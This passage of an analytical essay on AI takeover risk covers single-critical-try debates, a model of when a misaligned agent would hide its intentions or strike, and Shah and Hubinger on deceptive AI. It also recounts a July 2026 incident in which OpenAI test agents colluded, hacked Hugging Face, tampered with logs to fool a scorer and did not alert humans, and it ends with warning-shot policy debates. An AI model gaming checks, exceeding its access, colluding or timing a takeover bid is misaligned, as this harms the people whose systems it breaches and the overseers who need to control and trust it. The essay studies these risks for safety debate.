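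Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this objection soon after the 2022 list appeared. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he says Yudkowsky often switches between two claims: that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, and that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, which he rejects. He writes that researchers already had small models of alignment failures to work with, and standards for understanding the inside of an AI that they could not yet meet.

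Christiano also disputes the size of the jump. He argues that developers can keep training an AI as it gradually improves, so they don't have to train it at a low level of intelligence and hope that its good behavior survives a drastic leap. He also finds the point about deception misleading. Researchers can study deceptive behavior in advance, and if they solve it, they can then study the problems it was hiding. If they don't solve it, they lose anyway, so the hidden problems hardly change the overall odds.

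He nevertheless thinks an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup that leaves people little chance to resist. He thinks the problem is vastly harder for institutions than for science, because companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, and nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late.

Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that Yudkowsky's framing plays down trial and error. In the discussion under *Irretrievability*, he restated his view that every level of AI capability carries some probability of a catastrophe that people can't recover from. People can change that probability substantially by working with weaker systems first, which includes testing ways to align and control them, using them for research, and strengthening the world's defenses. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems,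 how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the ones that follow. Carlsmith also counts on people learning from failures that kill nobody. For example, developers might catch an AI attempting a takeover.

Yudkowsky claims that people will not learn enough from weaker systems. He denies ever having meant that they can learn nothing, and nobody in this exchange defends that view. Even the 2022 list says that weaker systems provide information. One commenter who takes his side compares the critics to someone who is asked whether this month's paintings will cover the rent and answers that selling paintings brings in money. But readers had some excuse for misunderstanding him, because the list is extremely negative about how useful the information from weaker systems is.

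The remaining disagreement is about how much work with weaker AI helps. Yudkowsky thinks the step from testable AI to superintelligence is obviously bigger than the step from NASA's test chambers to space, and that people understand AI far less well than NASA understood space. He adds that nobody can find out whether a man is safe with a billion dollars by lending him ten, because the man can work out when stealing is worthwhile. Marks replies that the essay makes clear that people can prepare for a critical try, but does not settle how much preparatory work with weaker AI is worth. He seems to be right. Three famous failures show that good preparation is sometimes not enough, but they don't measure how much a given year of work on weaker AI would reduce the danger.

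Another commenter treats "first" as a matter of degree. The first rocket into orbit was a first try, but sending new astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip hardly is. On this view, people can make a dangerous moment less of a first try by running realistic tests, and less critical by adding layers of defense. AI has an unusual disadvantage because, unlike a rocket, it can behave differently when it detects a test.

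The same commenter expects several critical tries, since each generation of AI may help build the next. Suppose each try fails with probability p and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of n tries fails is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a one-third chance of failing, a single try will probably go well, but the chance that at least one of two independent tries fails is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 percent. The tries are probably not independent. A method that aligned one generation is more likely to work on the next, and an aligned generation could help align its successor, but a hidden flaw could also pass to later generations. Both Marks and this commenter expect the series of tries to end, either in a catastrophe or in AI systems that can handle the problem from then on.

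### Whether gradual progress gives more chances

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which also says that humanity gets only one chance. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, replied that this holds only if AI progress makes a sudden leap. She argues that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She thinks the book assumes, without saying so, that today's systems are too different from a superintelligence for anyone to learn anything from them. As evidence against a leap, she recalls that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

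Max Harms, who works at MIRI, answered in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He also uses an asteroid analogy, in which astronomers discover the asteroid so late that there is time for only one mission. Everything people know about spacecraft is relevant to that mission, but they still get only one shot, because a miss kills everyone. Harms agrees that slower progress would help and that work on today's systems is useful, though insufficient. But he thinks Collier is wrong to count a weak AI's failed takeover attempt as a shot, because it teaches people something about weak AI without giving them experience with an AI that could succeed.

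Harms has the stronger argument on this point. An agent's strength can grow gradually and still exceed the combined strength of everyone else, and a failure that people could have survived before that point may be permanent after it. Gradual growth does make the last safe system more similar in ability to the first dangerous one, so what people learned from it is more likely to apply, but the two may still behave differently. Harms notes that an AI that can't take over may never scheme, because scheming would gain it nothing, although he adds that the first dangerous system could equally turn out to be much like its predecessors.

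Collier raises a different and better objection in her reply in the comments. She argues that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't necessarily be capable of taking over the world; it is true only by definition that one capable of taking over could do so. Taking over is hard and may depend on things that intelligence can't speed up, such as laboratory experiments in biology. It also depends on how people and other AI systems respond. She expects a wide range of capability in which AI outperforms human experts but still can't defeat everyone. In terms of the window, C, the strength the rest of the group can bring, may grow along with S, the upstart's strength. If C keeps up with S, the critical try will come late or not at all.

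The two also argued about the book's fictional AI, Sable, which thinks for sixteen hours one night and works out how to steer its own training and get around its restraints. Collier considers this the sort of leap that the book says its argument doesn't need. Another commenter objected that earlier models in the story had similar thoughts but weren't capable enough to act on them.

Real systems give some support to both sides. Collier points to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved like a jealous lover towards a journalist, and notes that such open hostility has become very rare. A commenter on Harms's post responds with the example of models that cheated on their assigned tasks. Their developers knew of the problem before release but couldn't fix it in time, though it has since become less severe. In both cases the companies reduced the problem after the public had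 seen it, which is encouraging for trial and error, but that method wouldn't work for a failure that nobody survives.

Collier and Harms ended up agreeing more than their titles suggest. Collier agrees that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but objects to the book's certainty. Harms concedes that the book does not prove everyone would certainly die.

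### The agent's own single try

An agent that tries to take over and fails may be shut down or retrained, so it too may have only one chance. A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that Germany also had only one chance in 1940, and that its plan worked. In a war, both sides have one chance, and each needs only to make fewer mistakes than the other. Having only one chance therefore isn't enough to show that people would probably lose.

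Much of what Yudkowsky writes about new and difficult projects should also apply to the agent. It has never taken over a world, and it can't rehearse the whole takeover without giving itself away. Its plan may fail under real conditions for mundane reasons, such as an equipment fault. It can reduce this risk by waiting until it is much stronger than it needs to be, which would also make people less likely to see an early, clumsy attempt.

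However, a defeat would be more final for people than for AI in general. An agent's failure would end its own bid, but other copies may still be running, and another developer may soon train something similar. People would therefore have to stop every attempt, since a single success would be enough to make an agent's dominance permanent. Each failed attempt would at least give people a chance to strengthen their defenses.

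### Why a band could fail and try again

When a forager band failed to stop a bully, one or more of its members died, but the survivors still had their weapons and their language, and the bully still had to sleep. Padlu shot the men who came for him, but the headman's gun was still just as deadly. A new upstart was also much like the previous one. A band that had dealt with one bully could use the same mockery on the next, and the same ambush if necessary, so it was seldom trying for the first time.

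For AI to be different, some agent or set of agents must become so strong that if people fail to stop it once, they can't try again. An unfamiliar opponent makes a first failure more likely, but as long as it remains weaker than everyone else combined, people can learn from the failure and try again, as the camp did with /Twi.

Chiefs and kings fall somewhere between a bully and the AI that Yudkowsky fears. Most of the world's people lost to them, but some later regained part of their control because rulers died, quarreled over succession, and needed soldiers and farmers who might refuse to obey. An AI ruler that still relied on people to run its power stations and repair its machines would leave them some of the same leverage, so losing to it might be terrible but not permanent. For the loss to be permanent, the agent would have to be able to keep control without help from the people it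 had defeated.

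## Whether an AI agent would show itself while still weak

An AI agent that expects to grow stronger may have reason to wait. If it would lose a bid for dominance today but win one next year, and a failed bid would get it shut down, it does best to behave well until next year. A violent man in a forager band had little reason to wait. /Twi, for example, would have been no harder to kill after ten quiet years.

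Waiting also leaves people less time to respond, because the window opens only when the agent makes its first recognizable bid. The upstart that doubles its strength every week left the others about ten weeks because it showed itself at a thousandth of their strength, but it would leave them only one week if it waited until it had half their strength. Growth therefore closes the window sooner and also gives the agent a reason to delay its first bid.

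### Why a patient agent would wait

Suppose an agent thinks that a bid made now would succeed with probability p, and a bid made in a month with probability q. During that month there is a chance h that people retrain it, replace it or discover what it is planning, and then it never gets to try. If it cares only about winning eventually, it should wait as long as

(1 − h) × q > p

An agent whose chances of success would rise from 10 to 20 percent over the next month should wait unless it is more likely than not to be removed in that time. If its chances would rise only from 90 to 92 percent, even a 3 percent risk of removal is enough to make it act now. A patient agent therefore acts before success is certain, once the improvement in its chances from waiting no longer makes up for the risk of removal.

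The inequality leaves out whatever the agent gains by cooperating. An agent that gets much of what it wants from obedient work has more to lose, so it might wait longer or never try to take control.

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the extreme version of this view. In their 2025 book, they expect a superintelligence to hide its full abilities and intentions, and to make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively. In the inequality, h is close to zero because people can't detect the agent's deception, and q keeps rising until the agent is nearly certain to win. The window is then zero, because the first sign people can recognize is the winning move.

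This is hard to dispute for an agent that much smarter than people, but it applies less clearly to the weaker agents that come first. To wait successfully, an agent needs a goal that will still matter to it in several months, a fair estimate of its chances of success, and enough self-control to pass every check in the meantime. Weaker agents may well lack at least one of these.

### Why an agent might act early

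The most obvious reason for an agent to hurry is that it may be replaced. AI companies bring out new models every few months and retire old ones. A model whose weights no longer change doesn't become more intelligent by waiting. It gains mainly from wider access and from people's growing reliance on it, so q may be barely higher than p while h is large. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of success now, a 6 percent chance in a month, and an even chance of being retired before then, waiting reduces its overall chance to 3 percent, so it should act at once.

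People would probably recognize such a bid, because the agent really would be trying to take power. They would also see it early, while the agent was still likely to lose, and they would know roughly when to look because people set the agent's retirement date.

But an agent may not mind being replaced by something that wants what it wants. If the successor shares its goals with probability s and would have the same chance of winning, waiting is worth

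(1 − h + h × s) × q

In the example, if s is 80 percent, waiting is worth 5.4 percent, so the agent should hold back. The more closely each generation of AI resembles the last, the less people can count on a desperate early attempt.

Agents may also overrate their chances of taking control. Those that overrate them most will tend to try first, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize. Early attempts should therefore be clumsy and easy to recognize. But developers are trying to prevent such attempts, and if their checks quietly stop the most misjudged ones, the first to get past them will come from an agent that is stronger or has better judgment.

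The chance of an early warning also depends on how many agents there are and whether they make mistakes independently. Suppose each of a thousand agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly deciding that it is strong enough to succeed. If they err independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and people would probably get a clear sign from a single weak agent. Identical copies in identical situations would tend to make the same mistake, so the chance of seeing any attempt would stay close to one in a thousand, and an attempt would involve all thousand copies. An agent may also act before it is ready if it expects a rival with different goals to act first.

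Finally, an agent may want only to finish its current task. Such an agent has no reason to wait until it is stronger, so it will take a forbidden shortcut as soon as it finds one. This produces the earliest warning signs, and probably the most, but they are also the hardest to interpret, because a program cheating on a test usually is just a fault to patch.

### Shah and Hubinger on failures before deception

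In 2020, two alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, argued over whether people should expect visible failures before AI becomes good at deception. Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be very similar, because developers would mostly copy or adapt a few of them. If the first system was deceptive, meaning that it behaved well only to avoid correction, and its developers missed this in training, the rest would probably be deceptive too. They could wait and then all turn on people at once, leaving no chance to recover.

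Shah replied that this requires a sudden jump in what AI systems can do together. If their combined ability grows gradually, some should try to deceive people and fail before any can succeed at a joint betrayal. A system about to be replaced might also try a plan it knew would probably fail, or a researcher might convincingly demonstrate that a system was misaligned.

Hubinger thought similarity between AI systems made several of these warnings less likely. A coordinated betrayal is less likely to fail, and a system whose successor will share its goals has little reason to resist replacement. If a system cannot hide its deception, its developers should notice during training and never release it.

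Another participant argued that no jump is necessary. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough have joined, even though their strength grows one sailor at a time. Similarly, AI systems may learn to deceive people and judge their own chances before they are able to win. Their first takeover attempt would then succeed. Shah accepted that there might be no failed attempt beforehand, but he didn't think this mattered much for predicting the future. He was thinking of smaller deceptions, such as an AI embezzling money from a company it runs. People constantly deceive each other without waiting until they can take over the world, and he saw no reason for AI to be different.

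Part of the disagreement was about words. Hubinger counted only obvious real-world harm from a system already in use, while Shah also counted laboratory evidence that could convince experts. Assuming gradual progress and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI could do the damage in question, Shah put 95 percent on an incident with minor damage, 90 percent on something comparable to a crime, 60 percent on major damage, and 20 percent on a failed attempt to take over the world. He made clear that these were intuitions. The probabilities fall as the incident looks more like a bid for power, which fits an agent's reasons for acting early, since the behavior of the agents with the least cause to wait is also the weakest evidence about takeover.

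### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 there was an incident of roughly the kind Shah had compared to a crime. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant each agent to work alone. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way.

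Some of the agents contacted one another and began working together to cheat. OpenAI later gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

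The tests started on July 7, and the agents were in contact by July 8. Some began looking for a way into Hugging Face on July 9, and one found working login details on July 10. On July 11 the attack grew within hours as hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join it. OpenAI's own technical report also dates the agents' contact to July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face to July 11 through 13. By the end, agents had run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

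At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by that morning. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that some outside process killed the runs, because the agents had not been discussing any point at which many of them would run out of budget together. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

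Only the lockout resembles leveling. Nobody has explained the larger setback to the attack, which came before OpenAI knew that its agents were attacking anyone, so the way the attack ended offers little reassurance.

### Twelve days, or eight weeks

The agents had given signs well before July. According to OpenAI, one of them left a message asking others for a missing file on May 12, during training. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages, and saw agents using the internet without permission. Staff on call traced a June 27 security alert to an ExploitGym test but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders repaired the damage, and testing resumed two days later. The leaders handling the problem had not grasped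 that agents were communicating on a large scale, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed these signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI began investigating its agents only after another alert on July 19, and on July 20 it found evidence connecting them to Hugging Face. It told the public on July 21.

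Detection took twelve days counting from July 8, or about eight weeks counting from the first observations in late May. By then the attack had been over for a week. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems, and on the day of the last alert they gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. It took even longer to establish how many agents were involved. Cotra began the investigation assuming that a few agents had broken out separately. She and her colleagues published the figure of 1,200 on August 26, seven weeks after the agents first made contact.

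That figure is probably about right, but the investigators had far too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

Twelve days is a long time for detection to take when the window for stopping an agent may be short. If these agents had been able to do something irreversible in that time, it would not have mattered how quickly people could agree on a response. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is a judgment in hindsight by the company that missed the signs, but it suggests that the signs were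 visible in the agents' reasoning and that nobody was monitoring it.

People outside the company could see only what it chose to share. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, points out in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that no existing policy on the risks of advanced AI would have required either company to disclose the attack, and adds that AI developers had long expected something like it.

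### Were the agents after a score or after power?

Early accounts, including Toner's, said the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* corrects the publication's earlier reports on this point. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to get the right answer to any of their tasks. But they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have just handed in their answers.

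Many people conclude that the agents were trying to get a high score and had no interest in power. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things." Haggstrom's *Going rogue* quotes an expert named Buckley, who warns against assigning the models motives without evidence and says they did not develop their own agenda. Some of the agents' behavior supports this reading. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might connect to the programs in its test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its run ended soon afterwards. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would probably have stayed interested in a company whose systems it had partly broken into.

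Cotra finds the agents' motives more worrying than this. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she says these motives were much closer to the ones that would drive an AI takeover than anything researchers had seen six months earlier. Older cases of cheating usually lasted minutes, or at most hours, and involved a single agent. These agents pursued projects for days. They also collected access and better internet connections without a specific plan, because those might be useful to the group.

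Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to find out something for the others. This suggests that they cared about more than their own scores, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the volunteers were nearly out of budget or believed they had already spoiled their chances. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment backed out of a more ambitious version when its own turn came, because it decided the risk to its task was too great.

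The two readings are compatible. The agents' final goal could have been a high score, as Buckley holds, with access to other people's computers as a means to it, as it would be for many other goals. Cotra would then still be right to worry about that access. This would also explain why the sign came so early. An agent that wants to pass the test it is taking now has no reason to hide until later, and people who catch it can easily mistake what they see for a test gone wrong.

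The incident also fits Shah's forecast, made in the 2020 argument, that crime-like failures would come before any takeover. Hubinger's point about similarity held up fairly well too, because over 90 percent of the agents already in contact before the attack joined it, most of them quickly. OpenAI found some that declined on ethical grounds, but Platformer reports that only three to six agents briefly considered alerting a human, and none did. A thousand people planning a burglary would almost certainly have included an informer. The incident did not test Hubinger's main claim, which concerns agents that deceive people while they wait for a better moment, because these agents were not waiting.

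### Whether the next sign will be as clear

OpenAI describes the incident as a warning shot, and it has added to calls for slower AI development. Cotra thinks it may be the clearest warning of its kind people ever get. The agents were able to do serious damage, yet they hardly thought about the people who might stop them. They tried to tamper with records of their own actions, but as far as the investigators could tell, they did so only to fool the automated scorer.

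Cotra doubts that this indifference will last. The same models can give sensible advice about a difficult mother, so they understand people well enough. They seem to have got their idea of the scorer from a research paper about the benchmark. If the paper had described human checkers instead, Cotra thinks the models would probably have put similar effort into fooling humans, and she does not think this would have been obviously harder. Companies may also start training agents on human judgments, which would teach the agents to pay attention to what people notice.

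A later incident might also stay inside the company. Hugging Face wasn't very important to the agents' plans, and without an outside victim there might have been no investigation. An incident would also be harder to investigate if the agents had succeeded in altering the records or no longer reasoned in readable English.

Nobody has been able to test the central part of this argument. OpenAI locked away the main model after the attack, so the investigators could not run it again with human checkers in the story. Cotra considers that a loss to research. Still, these agents spent days preparing for a check that existed only in what they had read, and they would plausibly have prepared for a different one. Ordinary safety tests may not settle the matter, because models increasingly suspect they are being tested.

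At the end of August Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating of six months before, the incident felt more than 50 percent of the way to a full AI takeover. Some readers thought she meant that a takeover might be six months away, so she expanded the passage to clarify. Her six-month forecast is only for a first step. By about the end of February 2027, she expects the leading agents to be capable of setting up a rogue deployment inside an AI company, meaning copies that run without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. In the interview she adds the condition that companies do not greatly improve their security first.

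She thinks events could escalate from there. The hidden copies might recruit newer models as the company trained them, and weaken the systems meant to catch rogue AI. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the copies could come to control the company. Each step is plausible, but each also gives people another chance to notice, and an agent capable of the first step may never attempt it. The 50 percent is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover.

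The six-month forecast is more definite, but it will be hard to check. A clumsy rogue deployment would probably be discovered, which would prove her right, but a skilled one would leave no public trace. If none has been reported by March 2027, that will be only weak evidence that she was wrong.

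## Whether a warning leads people to act

By the evening after Cephu moved his net, everyone in the Mbuti camp knew what he had done, and each of them knew that the others knew. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge. It makes acting safer, because a man who might get hurt confronting a bully alone can speak up if he is sure the others will back him. In a camp of a few dozen people, he can get that assurance from gossip within hours.

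The camp also knew whom to blame and what to do. The hunters had found Cephu beside his net, so nobody had to investigate, and the camp could mock him without any preparation.

An AI incident usually starts inside a company, which may keep it quiet. If it becomes public, governments and rival companies can disagree about whether the cause was a dangerous agent or a careless engineer. Even those that agree may be competing, so each would want another to slow down first.

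### Rivals who don't want to go first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if they all slowed down, but a company that slowed down alone could lose to the rest. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each company does best by not slowing down, regardless of what its rivals do. Even a firm promise from its rivals to slow down would not persuade it to do the same, so someone would have to punish the companies that didn't.

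Many people in the industry seem to have a milder problem in mind, in which a company would slow down if it could be sure of the others. Suppose it gains B if everyone slows down, loses L if it slows down alone, and gains nothing extra by carrying on. If it thinks the others will slow down with probability q, it should join them when

q × B > (1 − q) × L

so q has to be greater than L / (B + L). If slowing down alone costs three times what a joint slowdown is worth, the company must be more than 75 percent sure of its rivals. A frightening incident that doubled B would only lower that to 60 percent. The company would still need some way to check what the others were doing.

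It is not clear whether companies would stop building if they knew their rivals had stopped. In September 2026 Fortune quoted an AI researcher who said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Inspections could ease that fear by showing that rivals had stopped, but a company under commercial pressure may be most tempted to continue at exactly that point.

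Forager bands also faced a version of this problem, since every man would rather someone else shot first at /Twi. But they could decide in person who would act, and nobody profited from staying out of it.

### Eight criteria for a useful warning

In 2026, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, proposed a way to judge beforehand whether a type of warning shot would work. They count a warning as successful only if it leads to effective action, and they list eight criteria:

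- Likely: the event is plausible enough to happen at all.
- Timely: it comes while people can still prevent the worst.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
- Sudden: people experience it as a single moment and don't get used to it by degrees.
- Unexpected: it surprises the people whose minds need to change.
- Attribution: people believe AI caused it, whether or not AI did.
- Backlash: it makes people want to restrain AI development, not invest more in it.
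- Response availability: a workable policy already exists, and well-placed people are arguing for it.

If a warning had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the eight criteria, and the criteria were independent, it would have only a 17 percent chance of meeting them all. The criteria are not independent, however, since a sudden event is also more likely to be visceral. A warning that fails one of them might also still do some good.

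The contributors first consider a pandemic that someone starts with help from AI. They find this plausible because AI systems have already increased the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen, and companies' safeguards are imperfect. Such a pandemic would be visceral and sudden, and most people would not expect it. It might not be timely, though, because a severe pandemic could take up all of governments' attention while AI development continued at nearly the same pace.

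A bigger difficulty is attributing a pandemic to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The company whose model helped could search its records for the conversation. But it may not have kept the records or may prefer to hide them, and a careful culprit would have spread the work over several accounts and models. Even if everybody blamed AI, there might be little backlash, because doctors would be using AI to fight the disease. Companies could argue that the world needs better AI before the next pandemic.

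An attack on infrastructure such as power or water is easier to attribute to AI, because people already expect attackers to use AI and the speed of the work can reveal it. Such an attack is also likely, since hackers managed it before they had AI agents. In 2021 criminals held the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline to ransom, and the company shut down a pipeline that supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. Drivers there queued for gasoline and the White House got involved, although the attackers had never touched the pipeline's controls. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it. An attack apparently has to disrupt many people's daily lives to make an impression.

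AI-enabled cyberattacks might fail as a warning. If they get worse gradually, people may never experience a single alarming moment, and few would be surprised because experts have warned of such attacks for years. People would most likely respond by buying more AI for defense, since a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. If a hostile state had ordered the attack, people would blame the state rather than the AI.

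The contributors conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an appropriate response. They favor an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI, so they would consider fewer responses appropriate than someone who would be satisfied with better testing.

By the same criteria, the attack on Hugging Face was a fairly good warning. It was sudden, and it came before agents could do anything irreversible. OpenAI itself said that its agents were responsible, which settled attribution better than any outside investigation could have. But nobody went without fuel or lost a relative. The attack also took place during a test, so people could treat it as a failure of containment and ask for stronger containment rather than restraints on AI development.

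### Reasons to expect wasted warnings

In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to get used to small incidents. Models had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the world had mostly ignored it. They argue that each attempt is only slightly more competent than the last, so it isn't news, and that by the time one works it is too late to react.

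They also think people would learn the wrong lesson from a clear disaster. An AI clumsy enough to cause a disaster and get caught is much weaker than the one they fear, so people would guard against the weaker kind. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, the model's makers could say a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. In gain-of-function research, some biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and experts had worried for years that such a virus might escape from a laboratory. COVID-19 killed millions and might have started that way, so Yudkowsky and Soares would have expected governments to ban the riskiest experiments, whatever the pandemic's true origin. A ban would have disrupted little, because few researchers do this work. In August 2025 the research was still going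 on largely unhindered around the world.

That example is now a little weaker. By the summer of 2026 the United States had banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #179 Part 2*, though people can still do it with other money. This was only a partial response, and it came more than six years after the pandemic began. A delay that long would probably mean losing to an agent that can multiply.

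Yudkowsky and Soares accept that shocks can lead to action. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. They think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, provided that some of them had prepared. But the example also shows how easily a prepared group can use a shock to justify acting against the wrong target.

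*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several small incidents in the months before July 2026 that made little difference as warnings. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several break-ins, but within a month the urgency had gone. In April 2026 the company disclosed that its Mythos model had escaped from a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. The incident was much like the one in July, but Anthropic disclosed it deep inside a 244-page document.

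The July attack still got the public's attention, and the essay suggests that this was partly because the companies themselves said publicly that it mattered. That seems plausible, although the essay also notes that the attack was more serious than Anthropic's incidents because OpenAI's agents had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. If presentation matters this much, people won't necessarily get used to every small incident, but their alarm will depend on companies that could lose money by raising it.

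### Reasons to expect more from people

One writer on LessWrong made a more hopeful argument in 2026, finding it increasingly plausible, though without claiming it is likely, that people will get ambiguous warnings before a catastrophe. For example, a model that is very good at some things and poor at others might overestimate its abilities and fail in public. People could interpret such an event in several ways, so their response may depend on work done beforehand. They could commit to a response to a given kind of incident before they know which company it will embarrass. That would make it harder for them to panic, or to explain the incident away because responding would be expensive.

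Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he would support much stronger regulation if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. A politician or company that takes this position could say now what evidence would be enough, and others could then hold them to it.

The same writer cautions that people who hope for warnings may be tempted to exaggerate weak signs or even manufacture an incident. A commenter adds that AI safety researchers can raise only so many alarms before people stop listening. If they exaggerate an ambiguous incident that turns out to be trivial, people will take the next warning less seriously.

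The other hopeful argument is that leaders may act before a catastrophe happens. Politicians often wait for a disaster, but most disasters don't threaten them personally. A hostile superintelligence would kill or disempower them along with everyone else, so once they understand this they should treat it like a possible war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament.

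Governments built nuclear weapons even though they understood the danger, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how to disarm. A leader who is afraid of AI may similarly decide that the safest course is to have the strongest AI first. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, as in the Manhattan Project. Fear for their own lives would give leaders a reason to act, but they would also need some assurance that their rivals were holding back.

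A commenter doubts that leaders will come to fear an AI agent's dominance through reasoning, because most people form such beliefs emotionally. He thinks vivid fictional scenarios could partly take the place of a real disaster as a warning. Fiction would avoid the harm of a disaster, but people might easily dismiss it.

### What people did after July 2026

The companies were the first to react. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to Fortune. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had also forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, where it found three incidents in which its models had broken out of tests and hacked outside organizations. These steps took days or weeks. No law required them, and the companies could reverse them at any time.

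On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy expert who had talked to many of the signatories and said they did not want a pause now but wanted to have the option later.

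The statement did much to make concern common knowledge, because a worried researcher at OpenAI could now see that Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were worried too. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which the signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies.

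The statement committed nobody to anything. Soares complained that its wording had been softened to get signatures. He pointed out that "emerging risks" could mean current agents breaking into other companies or future agents replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but thinks that was the right choice. Vague wording lets people who disagree show that they share a worry, but they will still have to settle the disagreement before they can decide when to slow down.

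Politicians took slightly longer to respond. Altman visited Congress eight days after the disclosure, and when reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, he said "not really." On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to ask him for a briefing, and said they were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack in real time. On August 3, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep all relevant records. They also asked it to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it had them under control (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), but none of these letters could compel OpenAI to comply.

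The White House finished a framework for testing advanced models on August 1, but this was not a response to the attack. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that President Trump had ordered it in early June, after his staff dropped a draft that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Under the final version, companies may choose to submit a model for government review 30 days before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and does not clearly define which other models it covers. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not published it as of September 10.

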